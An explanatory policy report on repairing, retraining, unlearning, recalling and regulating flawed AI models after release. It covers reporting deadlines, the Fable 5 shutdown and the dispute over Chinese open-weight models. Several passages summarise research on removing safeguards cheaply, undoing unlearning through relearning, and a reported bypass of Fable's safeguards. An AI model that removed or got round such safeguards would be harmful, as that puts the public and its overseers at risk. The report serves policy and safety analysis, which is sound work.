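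If the developer publishes the correction under a new name, each user has to edit their code, and few seem to do so quickly. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* compared 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases from 310 open-source projects. The models used changed in only 14.4% of the pairs, while ordinary software libraries changed in 38.1%. Of 1,426 individual model changes, 1,263 added a model and 44 replaced one model with another. The study did not measure updates published under the same name, so its results don't cover repairs that arrive automatically. It also covered mature, active projects, and neglected ones are probably slower.

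Security warnings don't reliably persuade people to switch either. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched GitHub for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged as unsafe, and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) named in at least one project's code. Some of these references are harmless (the most common was to a test model), and a name in the code doesn't prove that anyone still runs the program. The developers also may not have seen the warnings.

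A fault can persist in models derived from a flawed one. One model flagged in the study, a sentiment classifier, has its original file in a format that can run hidden code when a program opens it. Of 24 models fine-tuned from it, only four had moved to Safetensors, a safer format. Converting a file is about the easiest repair there is, and it doesn't change how the model behaves.

Operators of hosted models can force people to switch by shutting the old version down, but most still wait until after the shutdown. *When the Model Retires* studied code changes in which programmers replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and estimated that 82% came after the shutdown date. The median change came 39 days after that date. Open weights can't be shut down this way, so someone whose software still works may never have a reason to look for a correction.

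#### Carrying a repair over to derivatives

People who have fine-tuned a model face the most work. In the same study, applications that only sent prompts to a model needed a median of six new lines of code to switch, while those that used a fine-tuned model needed 693 because the tuned version no longer worked with the replacement. The second figure comes from only 62 cases, but the difference is large enough to explain why the maker of a derivative might put off switching.

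There may be a shortcut. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) describes a way to reuse earlier fine-tuning when the base model changes:

*new derivative = corrected base + (old derivative − old base)*

The calculation in brackets gives the change fine-tuning made to each weight, and the maker adds those changes to the new base. In one experiment, researchers carried changes forward through successive versions of a base model and then trained a little more. Accuracy was 6.6% higher on the third version and 1.9% higher on the fifth than with ordinary fine-tuning alone.

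The experiment tested performance, but not whether a fault in the old base carried over to the new model. Subtracting the old base should remove most of such a fault, unless fine-tuning strengthened it. The method also needs the weights of the two versions to correspond. They should if the developer patched the old base, but probably won't if the developer retrained it from new random weights. Retraining, the more thorough repair, may therefore be harder to pass on to fine-tuned models.

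Someone who has only the derivative may be able to patch it directly. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a patch that restores safety behavior in fine-tuned models without further training. The patch is for organizations that reuse models from public hubs without knowing exactly how they were trained. It could help if fine-tuning had weakened a model's refusals, but it would not remove the influence of illegal or private training data.

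### Retraining on clean data

Retraining is the most complete repair for a model trained on bad data, because the new model never learns from the examples the developer removed. It also removes the effects of those examples that nobody has found yet. However, the developer still has to identify the bad examples, because the new model will learn from any that remain.

Retraining the original model from scratch usually costs too much for anyone but its developer. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million processor-hours to train. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, repeating that would cost $4.2 million, excluding staff. People who downloaded only the weights have to wait for someone else to rebuild the parent model. They can then retrain their derivative if they kept their own fine-tuning data.

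An outsider may have trouble telling whether a company retrained its model. *Change-Provenant Supervision* (2026) describes two add-ons for the language model Qwen3-14B, one trained under an old set of rules and one under an amended set. The training data required incompatible answers in 32 cases. Yet when the researchers left the source of the rules out of the prompt, the two versions produced identical plans in all 80 tests. The paper offers this as proof that such a result is possible and does not estimate how common it is. A regulator or customer should therefore ask for training records as well as test results, though the records may omit a dataset.

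### Unlearning

Unlearning is an attempt to get the benefit of retraining at a small fraction of the price. The developer starts with the finished model and two collections of examples: a "forget set" of material the model should lose, and a "retain set" that represents what it should still be able to do. One simple method trains the model to make this quantity as small as possible:

*error on the retain set − λ × error on the forget set*

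The model's error on the forget set has a minus sign, so training raises it while keeping the error on the retain set low. λ controls the balance. If it is too small, the model keeps the unwanted knowledge, and if it is too large, the model may lose general ability as well. Other methods work on the model's internal signals. RMU, for example, disrupts the signals in a single layer when the model processes material from the forget set.

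Results can look excellent right after unlearning, but they may not last if someone trains the model further, which anyone who has the open weights can do.

#### Whether the knowledge comes back

In a relearning test, researchers fine-tune the altered model on a little more data and check whether the removed knowledge returns, which it usually does. Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (2025) that fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the removed subject restored most of the hazardous abilities in a model treated with the unlearning method RMU.

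Such a test might teach the model the material again. Researchers can rule this out by dividing the forget set in two. If a developer tries to remove 200 unrelated facts from a model, for example, a tester can retrain it on 100 of them and ask about the other 100. Learning the first group should not help with the second, so if the model also answers correctly about the second group, those facts were probably still in the weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes this design and cites a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger that found recovery rates above 88%.

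*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning tends to bring deleted content back in an unlearned model, which ideally would not happen in a model retrained without that content. Someone who fine-tunes a repaired derivative for an innocent purpose may therefore undo the repair without knowing it. Tse and colleagues conclude that unlearning obscures hazardous knowledge more than it removes it. They add that a user can also put removed information back through the prompt if the model is good at learning from prompts.

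Methods designed to resist tampering do somewhat better. Casper and colleagues note that developers often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning examples or more, but that in tests by other researchers the best methods have lasted only several hundred training steps. An attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to alter even a model that withstood thousands of steps.

#### How the developers of these methods respond

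Some researchers now accept the criticism and claim less for their methods. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) introduced a method called K-FADE and tested it and two older methods against 200 fine-tuning steps of eight examples each. None of the three was robust. K-FADE held up best against fine-tuning on general text from Wikipedia, but training on related documents still restored the removed knowledge. The paper says that K-FADE does not effectively defend open-weight models.

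Another proposed use of K-FADE is for the developer to save the change it made to the weights and add it again after any later fine-tuning. Adding the saved change reduced the model's hazardous biological knowledge even after direct training on the forget set. A company that fine-tunes models on its own servers could do this for every customer with little computation. Holders of open weights could also apply the change, but nobody can make them do so.

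*BLADE* (2026) is also open about its method's limits. In one set of tests, a judging model gave the method an overall score of 0.97, against 0.83 for the next best, for forgetting the right material while still answering other questions well. But the paper also reports that both BLADE and a competing method did worse when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the forget set. A developer who looked only at the first result would greatly overestimate how well the repair had worked.

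Other researchers are trying to make the removal last. After standard unlearning, small changes to a model's weights can reverse the removal, so some newer methods train the model to stay unlearned under such changes. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* offers another explanation, arguing that older methods mainly alter the strongest patterns in a model's internal signals, which relearning easily restores. Its method also alters weaker patterns, and those changes largely survived a relearning attack.

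The most encouraging recent result comes from *Spectral Unlearning* (November 2026). The researchers removed a tenth of a dataset from a model, retrained the model on a random tenth of what they had removed, and measured how readily it completed an answer when given the opening words. With the best version of their method, the removed answers stayed nearly as hard to extract as they would be from a model never trained on them.

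That is a real improvement over methods that fail after a few examples, but the retraining used only 1% of the full dataset, and the method's developers ran the test themselves. Outside testers have often broken earlier defenses, so it would be unwise to release a dangerous model on the strength of this result. Unlearning is more useful when the model's holder wants the repair to work, such as a company that has to stop its model from reciting someone's personal details. The company can retest the model after each round of training and repeat the unlearning if necessary.

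### Orders to delete models

Deleting a model avoids the question of what its weights retain from the withdrawn material. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to delete models they built with improperly obtained data.

| Company and year of order | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to delete | Third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
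| Everalbum, 2021 | Its photo app misled users about face recognition and kept photos after they closed their accounts | The photos of those former users, and models and algorithms developed with users' images | The order concerned the company's own copies |
| WW International, 2022 | Its weight-loss app collected children's data without proper parental consent | The data, and models and algorithms developed with it | The order concerned the company's own copies |
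| Rite Aid, 2023 | Its stores used face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters | The images, and algorithms and other products developed with them | The company also had to tell third parties to delete theirs |

WW also paid a $1.5 million penalty, and Rite Aid had to stop using face recognition for surveillance in its stores for five years. The orders treat a model as something a company gained by breaking the rules. If Everalbum had deleted only the photos, it could have kept profiting from the face recognition that those photos helped build.

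These orders can work because the FTC knows which companies to address. A company that disobeys risks further penalties, so it has a strong reason to comply even though outsiders can't easily inspect its servers. The Rite Aid order also reaches the company's business partners, because Rite Aid could work out which of them had received its images and write to them.

Neither approach would reach the unknown holders of an open-weight model. None of the three cases was about a model that the company had posted for anyone to download. If the FTC gave a similar order to the developer of a popular open model, the developer could delete its own files and write to business partners, registered users and the hubs where it had found copies. It could not write to people it had never identified. Those people would not be parties to the order and could keep using the model without knowing that the order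 existed.

### Image models trained on LAION-5B

All four remedies were possible in principle for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the best-known model trained on LAION-5B. Thiel advised hosts to stop distributing versions without safeguards, which amounted to withdrawal and takedown and did not change existing copies.

Stability AI, which developed Stable Diffusion with outside researchers and Runway, tried something close to retraining a year before the Stanford study appeared. In November 2022 it released Stable Diffusion 2.0, a new model trained on LAION-5B images filtered to remove adult content. The filter relied on LAION's imperfect estimates of which images were unsafe. It probably removed many of the abuse images, but Stability AI had not checked the links against lists of known abuse material the way LAION did in 2024.

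Many users complained that the new model drew people badly, and Stability AI loosened the filter in version 2.1 a few weeks later. LoRAs made for version 1.5 also did not work with 2.0, because the two models processed text differently. In 2024, almost two years after the cleaner model came out, version 1.5 was still getting millions of downloads a month from people or their software. A replacement that does less of what users want and doesn't work with what they have built is unlikely to displace the original.

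Runway deleted the model from its own page in August 2024, but this did not change the weights of any derivative. Many derivatives would also be hard to trace. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues reported in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face name the model they were made from.

Removing the abuse images and retraining might not have been enough. If Thiel is right that models can combine what they learn from pornography and from ordinary photographs of children, a model retrained on the "research" version of Re-LAION-5B could still produce abuse images. Stability AI's filter for Stable Diffusion 2.0 reduced this risk by removing adult content.

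A private holder had fewer choices. Stable Diffusion's documentation puts the training of the first version at about 150,000 hours on a data-center processor, so retraining at home on one processor of the same speed would take about 17 years. The holder could try an unlearning method for image models, but would have no easy way to check that it had worked, since testing whether the model could still produce abuse images could mean generating illegal pictures. The practical choice was to delete version 1.5 and its derivatives, switch to a later model and give up any LoRAs that did not work with it. A conscientious hobbyist could do this in an afternoon, but a person who used the model to make abuse images had no reason to do it.

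## Reporting duties, legal orders and action against misuse

A person who uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make abuse images might delete the model if keeping it could lead to prison, but won't do so just because a developer asks. Few AI laws punish people for keeping a model or dataset. Most put duties on the developer, which may have to report the incident or obey an order to stop distribution.

### What European law requires

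Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. It defines recall as any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it after deployers have received it.

Both definitions depend on a measure's aim, so a developer could argue that it had recalled open weights by writing to every known holder and asking hubs to remove copies, even if most copies survived. The Act's term "deployers" also excludes people who use AI for personal, nonprofessional purposes, so the definition of recall does not cover a copy on a hobbyist's laptop.

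These definitions cover AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, but weights on their own are only a model. For general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, Article 93 allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict a model's distribution, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), the Commission's enforcement powers begin on August 2, 2026.

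The Commission sends its request to the provider, not to other companies that have downloaded the weights. National authorities can separately order a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous AI system that it built on the weights. Regulators can therefore use the Act against products whose makers are known, but it is of little use against weights shared anonymously by torrent.

#### The open-source exemption

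Providers of open-source general-purpose models don't have to prepare the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for regulators and for companies building on a model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. To qualify for this exemption, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's structure and use, under a license that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licenses that forbid commercial use or require very large companies to ask for separate permission, so many models described as "open" don't qualify.

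The exemption from documentation also ends if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was probably below it. Its 2.1 million H100 chip-hours of training would come to about 7.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations even if the chips had run at their full theoretical speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second at the usual precision. A model can therefore have millions of downloads a month without automatically coming under the strictest rules.

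#### Deadlines for incidents and stolen weights

Providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental-rights law. The definition does not list theft of model weights.

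Companies may sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The Code adds theft of model weights to the incidents that signatories must report, and it sets reporting deadlines that run from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
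| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Code's deadline for the final report is hard to apply to a leak, because weights on a torrent may circulate indefinitely. A company would be wise to agree early with the AI Office on what counts as resolution, such as closing the security hole and finishing the first round of takedowns.

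#### Datasets that contain personal information

The AI Act gives the Commission no power to recall a dataset published on its own, but EU data protection law applies if the dataset contains personal information. An organization that discovers a breach has 72 hours to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The UK has no counterpart to the AI Act, but its data protection law sets the same deadline.

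Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation also covers personal data that an organization has deliberately made public. If a person is entitled to have that data erased, the organization must take reasonable steps to tell others who are processing it about the request, and may take cost and available technology into account. Notifying others would be easier for BigCode, which can email The Stack's users, than for LAION.

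### Reporting a leak in California and New York

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most powerful AI models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of "frontier models", meaning models trained using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, ten times the EU's threshold.

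A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers that break the law face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Under California's SB 53, theft of model weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company that found its best model on a torrent would have no duty to report the theft under this provision if nobody had yet been hurt. A report would be most useful at that point, when officials might still help to get copies removed.

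New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that such an incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A company that investigates slowly may therefore have more than 72 hours after the incident to report it.

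The report is short and covers the date, why the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. According to Davis Polk, an office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the reporting system and may accept compliance with federal reporting rules instead. The state attorney general enforces the law, and victims cannot sue under it.

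The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered the theft or accidental release of weights if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt yet. A 2026 amendment brought the law closer to California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The change makes compliance easier for companies with one reporting team, but officials get less warning of a leak under the narrower Californian wording.

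### A leak discovered on a Monday

Suppose an American company with a large business in Europe discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday, January 11, 2027, that someone has stolen an unreleased frontier model. The weights are available by torrent, along with a file of European users' conversations. The company has signed the EU Code, and its shares trade on a US stock exchange. It knows of no injuries.

| Deadline | What the company has to do | Does it apply here? |
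|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, January 12 | Tell a suitable authority in California about an imminent danger to life | Only if the company finds such a danger |
| Thursday, January 14 | Notify the European data protection regulator | Yes, because of the conversations |
| Thursday, January 14 | Report to New York | Only if the company determined on Monday that this was a critical safety incident |
| Friday, January 15 | Tell investors in a securities filing | Yes, if it decided on Monday that the theft was material to them |
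| Saturday, January 16 | Send the AI Office a first report on the stolen weights | Yes, under the Code |
| Tuesday, January 26 | Report to California | Only if the theft results in death or injury |
| Saturday, February 13 | Send the AI Office an update | Yes, if the first report went in on January 16 and the incident is still open |

The first definite deadline applies to the stolen conversations and falls two days before the one for the weights. If the thief had taken only the weights of a smaller model from a private company outside the Code, perhaps none of these deadlines would apply.

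The torrent will spread much faster than the reporting process, as LLaMA's did. On Monday, the company should save evidence, close the breach and contact hosts, while a separate group prepares the reports. Reports don't remove copies by themselves, but they can still help, since an agency may know of related thefts or be able to reach a foreign host.

### The order that switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

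A legal order can do far more when the weights are still on the developer's machines. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected cybersecurity partners.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. The ban on foreign nationals covered Anthropic's own employees too. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison was running a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. The script got its last answer just before 9:58 p.m. and failed at 9:59, less than five hours after the letter arrived.

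#### The two sides' arguments

The government issued its order after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Sacks said the bypass made a cyberweapon usable and called the order a last resort.

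Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor software flaws. It argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to such methods. It also argued that new releases would practically stop if regulators withdrew every model with a narrow weakness. It supported a government power to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process with technical standards.

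Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable to write code exploiting one flaw, and that all eight other models Anthropic later tested could do the same. One was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Moonshot published a coding version under a permissive license that week, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the bypass could do nothing worse, the result is a strong argument against the order. The government might reasonably have feared that the bypass could do worse, because Fable shared its underlying model with Mythos, which was better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. A temporary shutdown would give officials time to check. That would justify a short pause more easily than an order without published reasons or a stated way to end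 it.

#### How the shutdown ended

On June 26 the government let a group of US organizations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) described the settlement as a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a separate program that checks requests and answers. It blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked a larger number of harmless programming requests. Every Fable user got it as soon as the service returned. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and to tell it about serious bypasses sooner.

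The day after the shutdown, Z.AI released its open-weight GLM-5.2 and promoted it as a model that businesses anywhere could run themselves, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. They argue that the order damaged foreign customers' trust in American AI even though the government reversed it.

#### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had often sent chip companies such letters about specific customers, but that a ban on every foreign national was unprecedented.

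Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, which the rules call a "release", can count as exporting it to their country. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, using a hosted model probably isn't a release, because the user receives answers without seeing the weights. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could argue that a foreign company can use the answers to train an imitation, but under its own guidance, the mere possibility of access to technology is not a release.

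The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23. In January, the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein interprets the bill as a sign that lawmakers doubted existing law covered such access.

Weights fit the export rules much better than a hosted service does. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself", and anyone who sends them abroad transfers a working model. But the rules have an exception for widely disseminated software, which applies once a developer has published the weights. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule on exporting model weights also left out published ones, according to the LessWrong post *The Open-Weight Paradox*, and the Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. The government's legal case was therefore weakest against the hosted service, even though its order worked completely there.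 Even a clear legal power over published weights would not have brought the copies back.

### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, on July 16, 2026. It scored near the top of industry tests and cost far less to use than comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that some administration officials were again considering restrictions on Chinese models. The administration had considered four measures the year before, but officials who opposed more regulation blocked them all.

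The last column of this table is an inference from whom each measure would have addressed.

| Measure considered | Whom it addressed | Likely effect on existing copies |
|---|---|---|
| Put Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts dealings without a license | US companies dealing with those developers | Uncertain for a free file that a company already has |
| Publish a security advisory | US companies, as advice | Cautious companies might stop using them |
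| Let companies host Chinese models only if they guarantee security and accept liability | US hosting companies | Some hosted copies would close; private ones would remain |
| Use powers over technology supply chains | US companies using the models | Businesses might have to stop; holders abroad would not |

None of these measures would recall Kimi K3 from a foreign server or an anonymous user's computer. An open-weight ban would mainly work through companies that have something to lose in the United States.

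#### The case for restrictions

Officials were mainly concerned about security, including possible hidden weaknesses in Chinese models and the use of those models in cyberattacks, and about distillation. The administration accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

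The evidence on cyberattacks gave little support for urgent action against Kimi K3 in particular. British and American government institutes jointly tested the model and found that its hacking abilities were significantly below those of other leading models. Restrictions based on the separate accusation of copying could punish Moonshot without reducing what people could do with the model.

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposed a general ban but wanted the government to ban any model that failed a safety review. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argued that such a ban could be enforced because people usually get large models from a hub and run them on rented cloud computers, and the United States can regulate many of the companies involved. MacCarthy saw offshore services as the main gap and proposed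 cooperating with China to close it.

Kimi K3's size supports his argument. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, the file would take up 1.4 terabytes, and holding it in memory would require 18 data-center processors with 80 gigabytes each. Few private users have that much equipment. But the argument is weaker for small models that run on a laptop, and even for Kimi K3 it doesn't cover a foreign government or company with its own data center.

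#### The case against restrictions

On July 24, a large group of companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026, Microsoft's copy). They argued that open weights increase competition, let customers control their own data and help defenders find security flaws. They conceded that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but said that prohibition was the wrong response.

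In another letter, 179 start-ups said denying them foreign models would be "a tax on intelligence", according to TechCentral.ie's *US v China*. They had a point, because a ban would affect law-abiding American businesses before it affected criminals abroad.

OpenAI and Google signed the open letter a few days late, and Anthropic did not sign it, according to Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a company statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He agreed that banning American businesses from using these models would do little about attackers, and instead wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

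He also doubted the letter's claim that wide access favors defenders. A capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, but producing and distributing a vaccine could take years. Whether attackers or defenders gain more may well differ between biology and software, where a defender can sometimes fix a flaw within hours.

Both sides had money at stake. According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese competitors. That conflicts with the impression Amodei gave, though a restriction need not be a ban. Nvidia, which led the opposition, sells the chips that people use to run open models.

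#### What the government did

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported on August 4 that the White House's voluntary framework for testing advanced AI before release covered only closed models and explicitly did not restrict open ones after release. Officials told companies the same day that they might extend the framework to open models, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

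The government also did not blacklist the main Chinese developers. In *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, Stan (2026) reported that an interagency panel had already approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October, the government had still not blacklisted the developers over distillation, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September that would let the government block unsafe models.

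If Congress gave officials power over open releases, a constitutional challenge would be likely. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights themselves. But they treat restrictions on releasing open models as an administrative prior restraint, a government limit on expression before publication. American courts usually view such restraints with suspicion.

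Since November 19, a US rule has required licenses for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot feared the usual six months between its major releases could double if it lost all its overseas computing power. Z.AI's next flagship model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. These measures may delay future models, but people who already have Kimi K3 can keep using it.

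### Laws against making, holding and sharing

Criminal law can reach private copies by making it an offense to possess them. The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 does this for a "CSA image-generator", a program or file made or adapted to create images of child sexual abuse. Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering one carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

The offense depends on what a model was made or adapted to do. It covers a LoRA trained to produce abuse images, but probably not an ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, even though that model can produce such images too. This limit protects people who use general tools lawfully, but prosecutors may have difficulty proving the purpose of a file with an uninformative name and no description. Police also have to find the file, usually by searching a suspect's devices.

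Images generated to test a model can also be illegal, so in November 2025 the UK government proposed letting approved developers and child-protection organizations legally test whether a model can produce abuse images.

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 19, 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rule.

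A woman who finds a model that generates images of her on a hub could probably use the Act to remove explicit sample images from the model's page. The model file isn't an image, so the Act doesn't clearly require the hub to remove it. To get the file removed, she would have to rely on the hub's own rules or another law. Meanwhile, anyone with the file could make new pictures of her.

#### Suits and fines against "nudify" services

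"Nudify" services turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes for paying customers. Many use open-weight image models, but their operators need a website and a way to take payments, which makes them easier to find than people who hold copies of the models privately.

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 such sites, which had received more than 200 million visits in six months. By June 2025, ten were offline or no longer available in California, and one company, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and stop operating such sites. These results are useful, but an operator can reopen under another name, and a site that blocks Californians may still serve users elsewhere.

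The UK communications regulator Ofcom fined Itai Tech, which ran a nudify site, £50,000 in November 2025 for failing to check that visitors were adults, not for the fake nudes themselves. Regulators can sometimes act sooner by enforcing a simple rule that a service has plainly broken, but an operator could comply with that rule and continue to make fake nudes from people's photographs.

### Who is liable for a modified model

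Suppose a developer publishes a model with reasonable safeguards, someone removes them, and a third person uses the modified model to hurt somebody. The third person is the easiest to hold liable, if the victim can find them. It is much less clear when the other two are liable.

Under the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, a person who modifies a general-purpose model usually becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. For gpt-oss-120b, a third would be about 700,000 hours on the chips used to train it. Removing a model's safeguards can cost tens of dollars, so nearly everyone who does it would fall below this threshold. The amount of computing power used for a change is a poor guide to how dangerous the change is.

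American state law has a different ambiguity, over who counts as a frontier developer. New York's threshold counts computing power used for the original model as well as for later changes, according to IRMI, and California has a similar rule. Read literally, someone who adds a little training to a frontier open-weight model might become a frontier developer, though lawmakers probably didn't intend to give hobbyists a frontier developer's duties.

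Compensation depends on other laws. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats AI systems as products, and member states have until December 9, 2026, to put it into national law. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, though a company that builds such software into its own product can still be liable.

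A person who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control takes on the maker's liability. The directive treats a change as within the maker's control if the maker authorized or consented to it. Open licenses let anyone modify the weights, so a victim could argue that the developer consented. The developer would reply that general permission isn't consent to a particular harmful version it has never seen. Courts will have to choose between these readings, and their choice could greatly affect companies that publish open models commercially.

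The United States has no federal law on this question, as Graylin and Rosenwasser point out, so victims mostly rely on state negligence and product liability law. A developer can argue that a criminal's deliberate act broke the causal link between its release and the harm. The victim can answer that the act was foreseeable, especially if the developer's documents discussed how easily people could remove the safeguards. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from escaping liability by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

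## Preparing for an incident before release

A developer has much more influence before release, while it still holds the only copies of the weights, than afterward. Some preparations, such as filtering the training data, affect every later copy, while others, such as approving each person who downloads the model, no longer limit access once somebody leaks the weights.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that the industry has no common standard for deciding when a capable model is safe enough to publish. Because misuse is so hard to monitor after release, the EU's Code of Practice encourages developers of open-weight models to focus on putting safeguards in place before release, documenting the model clearly, and telling companies that build on it about its risks.

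### Staged release and GLM-5.3

In a staged release, the developer first runs the model only as a service on its own machines, where vetted testers look for dangers. The developer publishes the weights last, so if the testers find something serious, it can still repair the model or cancel the release.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced the model on August 14, 2026, but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai gave access first to selected security partners, then more widely through an API, and published the weights on August 28. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai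 Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

| Stage | What Z.ai could still do | What it could not undo |
|---|---|---|
| Security partners test the model | Change it, end a partner's access or cancel the release | What the partners had learned |
| More people use it through the API | Change it for everyone, block users or shut it down | Answers that users had saved, which could help someone train an imitation |
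| Anyone can download the weights | Close its own download page and service | Copies that people had already downloaded |

Third parties published copies almost immediately. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3* that Unsloth, which publishes compressed models, had versions available from August 28. The smallest was 217 gigabytes, compared with 1,508 for the full model.

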